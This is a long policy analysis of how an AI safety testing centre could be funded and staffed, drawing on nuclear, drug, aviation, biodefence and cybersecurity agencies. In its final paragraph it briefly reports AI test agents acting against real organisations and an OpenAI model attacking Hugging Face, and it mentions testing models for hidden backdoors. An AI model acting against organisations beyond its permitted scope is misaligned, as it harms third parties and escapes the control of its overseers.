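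If AI agents took over a third of the research and security work in the 120-person team, the centre could manage with 56 people in those roles instead of 84, reducing the total to 92. At IFP's all-in cost per person, this would save $9.8 million a year. But if each of the 56 used $600 of AI a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in August 2026, the agents would cost $8.4 million a year, reducing the net saving to $1.4 million.

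A centre would probably keep the 84 and test more models, since it can't thoroughly test everything important now. Agents would still ease the hiring problem, because a centre with 24 empty posts could do more of its work while it looked for people. But if agents did the routine coding, the remaining work would be designing tests and spotting wrong results, which takes the experienced researchers whom companies pay most. The centre would then need more people on expert salaries, so a cap of 15 would be an even bigger obstacle.

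## What happens when a hazardous industry pays for its own oversight?

A government that struggles to pay for AI testers could ask AI companies for the money. American nuclear operators already pay most of the cost of the agency that regulates them, and drug companies pay most of the cost of reviewing new medicines. Drug fees alone came to $1.46 billion in fiscal 2025, about 17 times the $84 million that IFP thinks a well-equipped AI centre needs. Fees have helped agencies hire staff and work faster, but they have also given the companies that pay them a say in deadlines and priorities, and presidents have still proposed cuts. On current figures, a levy of about 0.12% on Anthropic's revenue alone would cover the $84 million.

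### Reactor owners pay for the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. In a 1990 law to reduce the federal deficit, Congress told it to recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it licenses. Those companies complained that they were paying for work that did not benefit them, and Congress later lowered the target in steps to 90%. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 restored the 100% target but excludes certain activities, which taxpayers fund.

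The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts with a budget of $971.5 million and subtracts $152.6 million for activities that taxpayers cover, such as homeland security work and relief for universities and small firms. After minor billing adjustments, the commission has to collect $818.8 million, or 84% of the budget. It expects $188.2 million from service fees, mostly charged at $337 an hour to companies that apply for licences or undergo inspections. Annual fees bring in the other $630.6 million. Operators of the 95 working reactors owe $527.6 million of this, or about $5.55 million per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the annual fee is a little under 2% of its revenue.

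Some of the money pays for research. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists 2,802 full-time equivalents for the agency in 2026, and its research lines add up to $66.2 million and 163 full-time equivalents, about 7% of the budget. NRC researchers check companies' technical claims and look for problems that may appear later, such as ageing steel or cyberattacks on control systems. Reactor owners pay for most of this through the annual fee, even when a study doesn't concern their plant. The 2019 law excludes university research from the fees, so it depends on money from Congress. The 2027 request includes no money for the NRC's university programme, which received $12.4 million of carried-over money in 2026.

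Fee funding has not protected the rest of the research either. The administration wants to cut that research by 17% in 2027, to $54.8 million, and the whole agency's budget by 8.1%, or $79.1 million. Because the industry pays for its regulator through fees, licensees would get $62.7 million of that saving and taxpayers $16.5 million.

Regulators may also go easy on a company that pays them. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and wanted the owner to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to limit the owner's costs. That doesn't show the fees were to blame,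 since tax-funded regulators also defer to industry.

### The utilities' own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks, utility executives had decided they needed "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety", as one of them put it in an early NRC transcript. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 history *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities were protecting themselves as well as the public, because an accident at one company's plant could turn voters against all the others.

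Nuclear utilities pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. It spent $113.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*. That is about $314,000 per person, close to IFP's all-in cost for an AI tester. Federal pay limits don't apply to INPO, which paid its president $7.6 million that year.

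Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collect data from every plant, visit the sites and write up each serious gap as an "area for improvement" that the owner is expected to close. They also run the accreditation of the plants' training programmes, which counts towards meeting Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

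No American plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Both save money, and INPO's Jeff Place estimates that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

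INPO has sometimes needed help from the regulator, the NRC. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's pressure on the company's board helped to force out senior managers only after the shutdown.

AI companies could set up a similar body, but they have less reason to be frank with one another. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and might gain from a rival's embarrassment. INPO is also having trouble getting new companies to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo, one of the start-ups, said it was too early to commit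 fully. An industry body that works for established companies may therefore fail to attract the ones that take the most risks.

### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took more than two years to review a new medicine. Companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that Europeans were getting drugs sooner. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees. In return, the FDA committed to performance goals, as its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* describes. These include target times for its decisions, now about ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one, usually counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete.

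Fees have since overtaken tax money as the larger source of funding. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, drug review cost $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025, and fees paid for 77% of it. The programme used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. A company pays about $4.3 million to submit a full application with clinical data, and about $404,000 a year for each approved product that the fee covers. The agency aims to raise only a fifth of the fee money from applications, so a slow year for new drugs does not leave it without funds. It also pools the fees, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular application.

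Congress worried that fees would replace taxes, so the law lets the FDA collect and spend fees only on three conditions. Congress must give the agency as a whole at least as much tax money as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. It must also specify the amount of the fees in an appropriation. The FDA must spend at least as much tax money on drug review as in 1997, also adjusted for inflation. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says this rule "prevents fees from supplanting taxpayer funding".

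In practice the floor is too low to protect much of the FDA's tax funding. The agency as a whole needed $1.59 billion of tax money to meet the first condition in 2025 and received $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut more than half of it without losing the fees. For drug review, the FDA had to spend $287.6 million of tax money and spent $399.0 million. The rule has also hurt the FDA's other work. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the agency had cut back that work while protecting drug review. A similar rule for an AI centre would need a floor close to current funding, and $10 million a year would be too low a starting point.

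The FDA reviewed new drugs faster after it began collecting fees from drug companies. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says the delay relative to other countries has been "substantially eliminated". It has an interest in saying so, because the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees unless Congress renews them by 30 September 2027. But the fees themselves may not have been essential. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, not on whether fees or taxes paid them.

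### Did the deadlines make medicines less safe?

Carpenter returned to the subject in 2008 with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They noticed that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. If reviewers were rushing, those drugs should have had more safety problems later. Compared with drugs approved at other times, they had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

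FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that they found no significant difference after correcting them. Carpenter's team accepted some of the corrections, repeated the analysis and maintained that the pattern held. In 2012, a larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

The best later evidence is a 2017 study in *JAMA* by a separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, of 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events afterwards as the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This effect is smaller and more believable than the earlier one. It still doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, because a drug with puzzling trial results might both take reviewers until the deadline and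 be riskier.

The fees may have been worthwhile even if hasty reviews did some harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. Patients gain directly from getting a medicine earlier, but it is less clear that the public gains as much from getting an AI model a month sooner. An AI centre that took fees in exchange for deadlines would face the same pressure to hurry, probably with less benefit to the public. If it had to accept deadlines, it should be able to report that it had not finished its tests, and the lack of a result should not count as a pass.

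### Passengers pay, and manufacturers do the checking

In aviation, the money comes mainly from travellers. Congress created the Airport and Airway Trust Fund in 1970, when air traffic was outgrowing the airports and the air traffic control system. Airlines collect a 7.5% tax on domestic tickets and a charge for each leg of a journey, and the fund also receives taxes on fuel, cargo and international travel. It pays for most of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had about $20 billion and 45,000 staff in fiscal 2024. Of that budget, about $1.7 billion went to the office that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, which had more than 7,000 staff. The fund also paid for the FAA's $280 million research account.

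The aviation taxes that help fund the FAA expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let them lapse for two weeks in 2011, and the FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home. In 2020 Congress suspended the taxes to help airlines through the pandemic, then put $14 billion of general tax money into the fund they support. A levy on a single industry raises less money in a downturn, even if the industry still needs as much oversight.

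The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen these employees itself, under FAA supervision. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

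Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft from the FAA, its customers and pilots. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

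Passengers' taxes freed the FAA from needing Boeing's money, but it still relied on Boeing's engineers. In December 2020, Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve individually the employees who do the delegated work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Delegation has a good record overall. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without an accident that killed more than one passenger. The 737 MAX is a reason for an AI centre to employ enough testers to repeat a developer's most important tests itself, however the centre is funded.

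### What would a levy on AI developers raise?

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a levy of 0.1% would raise $68 million a year from annual revenue of $68 billion, almost seven times what Congress gives the US centre. In the same quarter of 2025, revenue was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year. The table shows the levy rate that would have funded centres of three sizes if only Anthropic had paid.

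| Yearly cost of the centre | Rate at 2025 revenue | Rate at 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million (the administration's 2027 request) | 0.48% | 0.04% |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate) | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| $149 million (IFP's estimate plus heavy use of AI agents) | 2.7% | 0.22% |

Other developers would share the bill, so the actual rates would be lower. But a fixed rate is a bad idea in an industry that grows this fast. If Congress had set it at 1.5% in autumn 2025 to raise $84 million, it would now be collecting about $1 billion a year from Anthropic alone. If AI revenue crashed, the levy would raise too little to fund the centre. The NRC avoids both problems by starting with the budget Congress has approved and dividing the bill among the companies it licenses. An AI levy could work the same way, with each developer's share depending on its revenue. Profit would be a worse basis, since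 Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and would have paid nothing.

NIST could not introduce such a levy by itself. As the NRC explains in its budget request, a 1952 law lets federal agencies charge identifiable customers for services, but they have to hand the money to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it. Charging only for tests would backfire, because the US centre's tests are voluntary and a company could avoid the fee by refusing them. The levy would have to fall on every large developer, including those that decline to cooperate.

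### Few payers, and some that pay nothing

The NRC can lose a payer without much trouble. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the total bill stayed the same, the others would each pay about 1% more. If six AI companies split a bill equally and one left, the others would each pay 20% more. But one or two companies would probably pay most of the total, and everyone at the centre would know which ones. Those companies would have a strong case for being consulted about how the centre spent their money, and could lobby together for a smaller budget whenever its findings embarrassed them.

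Congress can weaken the industry's influence by collecting the money through the Treasury and by keeping the centre's test results out of any negotiation over fees. The FDA is a cautionary example, because it negotiates its goals with the companies it regulates before Congress renews its fees every five years. Taxpayers should also keep paying a substantial share, so that the centre could carry on if a company went bankrupt or challenged the levy in court.

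A levy can also keep small companies out of the market. Six equal payments of $14 million would cover IFP's centre. Each payment would be 0.02% of a year's revenue for Anthropic, but 28% for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Older regulators have had to make exceptions for this reason. The NRC charges developers of advanced reactors $154 an hour for much of its work, less than half the normal rate, and taxpayers make up the difference. In 2025 the FDA collected fees on the equivalent of 68 full drug applications and charged nothing for another 51, mostly for rare diseases and small firms' first products. For AI, the simplest exemption would cover the first $1 billion of revenue. With a levy of 0.1%, this would reduce the centre's income by only $1 million a year for each large company.

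An American levy would raise nothing from some of the models that most need testing. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights without paying Moonshot AI, and the levy would be hard to collect from a Chinese company in any case. American developers would therefore pay to test their foreign rivals' products. They might not mind, since the results have so far made American models look good, but a centre they fund would find it harder to convince other countries that its comparisons are fair.

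The government could divide the cost as the NRC does, with the industry paying for work it makes necessary and taxpayers paying for work that serves the country as a whole. In IFP's budget, developing and running tests accounts for about 74% of the cost of the four workstreams. A levy covering that share of the whole $84 million would raise $62 million, and taxpayers would provide $22 million for standards, international work and bringing experts into government. Taxpayers could also cover the tests of foreign models.

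A levy could also pay for research, as it does at the NRC and the FAA. The FDA can spend its fees on research related to drug review, though for the first ten years it could not legally use them to monitor drugs already on the market. Congress would have to define the permitted uses broadly from the start, or the centre might have money to test a model before release but none to find out how criminals used it afterwards. Fees suit research that helps testers do their job better than they suit long-term work on alignment, which may help companies that don't exist yet and which the companies paying now have good reason to call someone else's responsibility.

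Levies also attract political attention once an industry is in favour. After a presidential order to speed up licensing, the NRC's 2026 rule set fixed caps on service fees. If a review costs more than the cap, the agency has to cover the difference or do less work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports new reactors and generally favours fee reform, but in its *NIA Public Comments* it objected to the caps and doubted that they would make the NRC more efficient.

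### Auditors by the end of the year

The United States has so far chosen a cheaper arrangement, in which AI companies pay for private checks and the government collects nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They promised to have outside auditors monitor the safety of their models, and on 3 December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

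The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and it sets no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). It asks the companies to hire auditors before the control standards are due, so the first auditors may have to help decide what to check. Few people can audit a frontier model, so the auditing firms will compete for staff with the US centre, which can't match their salaries.

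The companies will hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. In their experiment, published in 2013, they randomly moved some factories to a system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

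An inspector who measures smoke from a chimney twice can expect similar results, whereas two competent teams might disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. But AI auditors have the same incentive as smoke inspectors to please the company that pays them, and the remedy would cost little. The six companies could pay their audit fees into a common pool, and the US centre could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. This would weaken the incentive and show the centre which auditors to trust.

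## What happens when taxpayers fund protection against rare disasters?

Drug companies and nuclear operators can pass their regulators' fees on to customers. A vaccine against a smallpox attack has no customers until somebody attacks, so taxpayers have to fund it. American spending on such protection has tended to jump after an emergency and then shrink faster than the danger. Federal grants that prepare states for health emergencies lost about half their real value in the decade after 2003. More recently, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost a third of its staff in 18 months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has lasted since 1967, but accidents happen often enough to justify its budget.

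### A guaranteed buyer for vaccines

In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and politicians killed five people (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The government wanted vaccines and treatments for such attacks, but drug companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on products that only the government was likely to buy.

Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, guaranteed drug companies a buyer. The homeland security department first had to find that a disease or poison was a serious threat to the country. The health department could then sign a contract that fixed the price and quantity of a product up to eight years before delivery, a limit later extended to ten. It could pay up to half of the money as the company reached agreed stages of development, and the rest depended on delivery.

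Companies had to believe the money would still be there years later, so Congress provided $5.593 billion up front for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. *The Project BioShield Act*, a June 2014 Congressional Research Service report, shows what the health department bought with it.

| Threat | Money committed | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1,456 million | 29 million doses of vaccine and 145,000 doses of two treatments |
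| Smallpox | $1,085 million | 24 million doses of vaccine and 1.7 million of an antiviral drug |
| Botulism | $476 million | 200,000 doses of antitoxin |
| Radiation | $234 million | Four drugs |
| Nerve agents | $58 million | A drug to stop seizures |
| Total | $3,309 million | |

The first contract, signed in November 2004, failed. The department had agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a deadline, the department cancelled the contract in 2006, and the company kept only about $2 million. Paying on delivery limited what taxpayers lost but did not prevent the delay. The department bought an older vaccine instead, at about $24 a dose, twice VaxGen's price.

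Congress took back or moved the other $2.3 billion, 41% of the total, but only $25 million of it left health protection altogether. Congress moved $1.8 billion to the development of similar products that were not yet ready to buy, $304 million to basic research on infectious diseases and $137 million to preparations for pandemic flu. Few finished products were on offer, and the health department was committing only $330 million a year when Congress had planned for $560 million. Congress is likely to take back or move money set aside for a decade if the agency can't use it on time.

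### What changed with annual funding

When the ten years ended, Congress went back to deciding the amount each year. It had authorised an average of $560 million a year for 2014 to 2018, but for 2014 it appropriated $255 million. Developers told Congress that annual funding made it harder to attract investors and to justify these projects over others. The Congressional Research Service points out that NASA and the Pentagon manage long, complex purchases with annual funding. Congress also let the department keep the 2014 money until it was spent, so the department would not lose it if it had nothing to buy that year.

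Annual funding made BioShield's budget less predictable, but the drop did not last. Congress appropriated $510 million for 2016 and about $825 million for 2024, well above the old average of $330 million even after adjusting for inflation.

A bigger weakness was upkeep, because vaccines expire and a large purchase can be worthless ten years later. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, began spreading in 2022, the BioShield smallpox vaccine was the best protection against it. But most of the American doses had expired by then, and the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable ones. The manufacturer had more in Denmark, but they took weeks to arrive.

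### Preparedness money follows the last emergency

Vaccines are of little use without local staff to give them, and federal grants pay for many of those staff. The table shows funding for the two main grant programmes, rounded to the nearest $5 million. The figures come from federal budgets, which the non-profit Trust for America's Health has tracked for years.

| Fiscal year | State and local health departments | Hospitals | Emergency money for that year's crisis |
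|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | $135 million | – |
| 2003 | $1,040 million | $515 million | – |
| 2006 | $825 million | $475 million | Pandemic flu: $6.1 billion |
| 2009 | $745 million | $395 million | Swine flu: $7.7 billion |
| 2013 | $625 million | $360 million | – |
| 2015 | $660 million | $255 million | Ebola: $5.4 billion |
| 2016 | $660 million | $255 million | Zika: $1.1 billion |
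| 2020 | $675 million | $275 million | Covid-19: more than $100 billion |
| 2023 | $735 million | $305 million | – |

After inflation, preparedness grants to health departments fell by 53% between 2003 and 2013, and by 57% between 2003 and 2023. Emergency money did not make up for this because it came late and ran out. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika in February 2016, and Congress agreed to $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season. Meanwhile, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took $44 million from the preparedness grants to pay for the response. Health departments are also reluctant to hire permanent staff with money that will soon stop. The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News counted at least 38,000 state and local public health jobs lost between the 2008 recession and the arrival of Covid-19.

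Some of the decline was reasonable. Laboratories bought equipment in 2002 and 2003 that they did not need to replace every year, and the first estimates of the danger may have been too high. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar argument for ending BioShield: the United States had not suffered a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack since 2001.

But quiet years are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a serious attack is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the danger is high, and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, if it is low. After ten quiet years, they should lower their probability that the danger is high from 50% to 60/(60 + 95), or about 39%. Their average estimate of the yearly risk then falls from 2.75% to about 2.2%, a drop of about a fifth, whereas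 the grants fell by more than half. If the programme had deterred or stopped attacks, the quiet years would justify an even smaller cut.

### CISA's growth and losses

Congress created CISA in November 2018 from an existing part of the homeland security department. It protects civilian federal networks and helps companies and local governments that run power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million* attributes the rapid growth of the agency's budget to two attacks. In the SolarWinds case, discovered in December 2020, Russian spies got into federal agencies through a software update. In May 2021 criminals forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast.

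The staff figures in the next table come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). They start in 2020 because earlier counts include guards at federal buildings.

| Fiscal year | Annual appropriation | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.7 billion | – |
| 2020 | $2.0 billion | 2,102 |
| 2021 | $2.0 billion, plus $650 million in pandemic relief | 2,392 |
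| 2022 | $2.6 billion | 2,671 |
| 2023 | $2.9 billion | 3,155 |
| 2024 | $2.9 billion | 3,395 |
| 2025 | $2.9 billion | 3,178 |
| 2026 | $2.6 billion | 2,285 (March) |
| 2027 | $2.5 billion (requested) | 2,865 posts (requested) |

The agency's staff shrank much faster than its budget. MeriTalk reported that by April 2026 the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025, after layoffs and resignations. The administration asked Congress to cut about $490 million from the agency's 2026 budget, and Congress cut $268 million. The January 2026 agreement on that budget set aside $20 million for hiring for "critical positions", according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But funding can't stop staff from resigning, and the money came late because Congress did not pass the department's 2026 budget until 30 April, seven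 months into the fiscal year.

For 2027 the White House announced a cut of $707 million. The same request also produces three smaller figures:

- $386 million, measured from the 2025 budget;
- $361 million, in the appendix to the president's budget;
- $118 million, measured from the 2026 budget that Congress passed four weeks after the request.

CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) suggests that the documents used different starting points. Transfers may explain more of the gap. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes the cut of about $385 million as the net figure after transfers and other adjustments, and the administration wants CISA to take over work from an office that counters weapons of mass destruction. If transfers do explain part of the gap, $707 million is closer to the cut in CISA's existing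 work, and the smaller figures understate what its cybersecurity staff would lose.

The 2027 request would remove 867 posts at CISA, but most of them were already empty. In March the agency had 3,732 funded posts and only 2,285 people, so the request would leave room to hire about 580 more. Clark and Mannix (2026) warn in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the cut could lead to 900 more layoffs, a figure that should be read with these vacancies in mind. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he wanted about 2,800 staff (CyberScoop, 2026), so the government is recruiting to replace some of the people it had just pushed out.

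### The case for the cut, and the reply

The White House budget office said CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". It also accused the agency of waste and of duplicating state and federal programmes. The censorship complaint stems from the agency's work against false claims about elections. President Trump dismissed its first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs defended the security of that year's vote.

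Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that CISA had been spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and that Republicans in Congress had asked for that work during Trump's first term. That was less than 0.1% of its budget. CyberScoop adds that the 2027 budget document reuses wording from the year before and lists offices that CISA had already closed. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) calls one group of these offices, which dealt with states and companies, a main link to the owners of critical infrastructure, so closing them probably weakened the "core mission" that the White House says it wants to protect.

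The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, shares Democrats' concern about the cuts and told Mullin that he was worried about staffing and money. Even so, the House Republicans' draft budget would give CISA $2.4 billion, slightly less than the president requested, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, reported that the president's nominee to run the agency, Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about its budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing.

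Nobody has shown how much protection the country lost. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August Democrats asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to find out. One of the people who had left CISA was David Stern, who drove a programme that warned organisations when criminals had entered their networks but not yet locked their files. CISA said it sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. This count is about the best evidence a preventive agency can offer, since each warning has a date, a recipient and an attack the recipient can confirm. Most of CISA's other work leaves no comparable record.

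### The crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 430 staff and had a budget of $140 million in 2024. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, more than 1,000 a year, as well as major railway, road, pipeline and marine accidents. Its budget works out to roughly $326,000 per employee, close to what IFP assumes for an AI centre.

The board finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't regulate. The transport secretary has to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help, but the board controls the wreckage and the flight recorders and can demand documents. Courts can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid of its findings.

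The US National Transportation Safety Board's advice can take decades to have an effect. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for systems that stop a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them on many lines until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. An organisation with less secure funding might have closed before Congress acted.

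The board's independence is limited. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party, but President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

### The experts Congress closed

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get independent advice on science. Six Democrats and six Republicans, half from each chamber, supervised the office. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear weapons to cancer screening. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, or $45 million in 2024 prices.

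Some of those reports made the office enemies. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too unlikely to base policy on. President Reagan had proposed such a defence the year before, and some of his supporters never forgave the office.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut the cost of Congress, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy cut. Critics said its reports took up to two years, often longer than Congress could wait, and that universities and other agencies could supply the same advice. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, persuaded the House to save part of the funding, but the final budget paid only for closing the office, which shut in September 1995.

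Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to revive it, but the final budget did not include the money. GAO has restored some of the lost capacity, though this took more than two decades. It began doing similar studies in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019.

### Why did one survive?

Visible accidents probably help protect an agency from cuts, but they don't guarantee its safety. When a crash kills identifiable people, their families want answers, and a politician who had just abolished the investigators would have to explain why nobody was coming. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lacked this protection because its best result was to keep Congress from making a bad decision, which few voters would hear about. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), however,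 lost a third of its staff even during a period of frequent cyberattacks.

The breadth of an agency's work also seems to affect how exposed it is to political attack. The NTSB investigates why particular vehicles crashed. OTA studied almost any question that a committee sent it, including questions that already divided the parties. CISA did mostly technical work, but one programme costing $2 million gave the White House a reason to attack the whole agency.

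Legal duties helped the NTSB more than they would help an agency without allies. American law and an international aviation treaty both require investigations, and aircraft makers want foreign governments to trust the results. OTA worked mainly for Congress, so when Congress lost interest, no airline or manufacturer had much at stake. An agency also needs funding to carry out its legal duties. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate accidents at chemical plants in much the same way, but the board did not open until 1998 because it had no funding. President Trump proposed abolishing it in his first term, but Congress kept funding it, at around a tenth of the NTSB's budget.

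Four agencies are too few to separate these causes, and choosing different ones could lead to a different conclusion. The most plausible explanation is that the NTSB survived because many people outside government would quickly notice if it were gone, and because its narrow remit kept it from making unnecessary enemies.

### How far these cases apply to AI security

BioShield's guaranteed purchases would suit only a small part of AI security. A government can promise to buy an anthrax vaccine ten years ahead because the disease will be essentially the same when the vaccine arrives. It could not sensibly order an AI test that far ahead, because some tests have started to lose their value within months. A guaranteed purchase makes more sense for secure computers. Nevo found that parts of a facility able to resist the most capable states do not exist yet, and companies have little reason to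 develop them if governments would be almost the only buyers. As with BioShield, the government could pay some of the money during development and most of it once the equipment had withstood an attack by government testers.

The decline of the preparedness grants is more directly relevant, because a testing centre also depends on a permanent trained staff. The pattern is more dangerous in AI because lost staff are harder to replace. A health department that loses its epidemiologists can hire others with much the same training from universities and hospitals. An AI centre has to recruit from a few companies that pay far more, and whoever it hires in an emergency will need time to learn its tests. A surge of money after a disaster would therefore buy less than the same money spent steadily beforehand.

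CISA's experience suggests a risk for the US centre, whose instructions include checking Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. These checks are probably a small part of the centre's work, as similar work was at CISA. But a later administration could call them political policing and use them against the centre's cyber and biological testing too. Congress could give these checks to another agency, or limit the centre to questions with technical answers, such as whether a model contains a hidden backdoor.

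An AI version of the NTSB would have incidents to investigate, since AISI's test agents have acted against real organisations and an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. However, the evidence in such cases is on the company's own computers, and the American and British centres have no general power to demand it. The NTSB relies on Boeing's engineers to explain an aircraft, but it doesn't need Boeing's permission to recover the flight recorder. A major crash investigation also takes a year or more. That is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for thirty years, but an AI company may have replaced the model before the report comes out.

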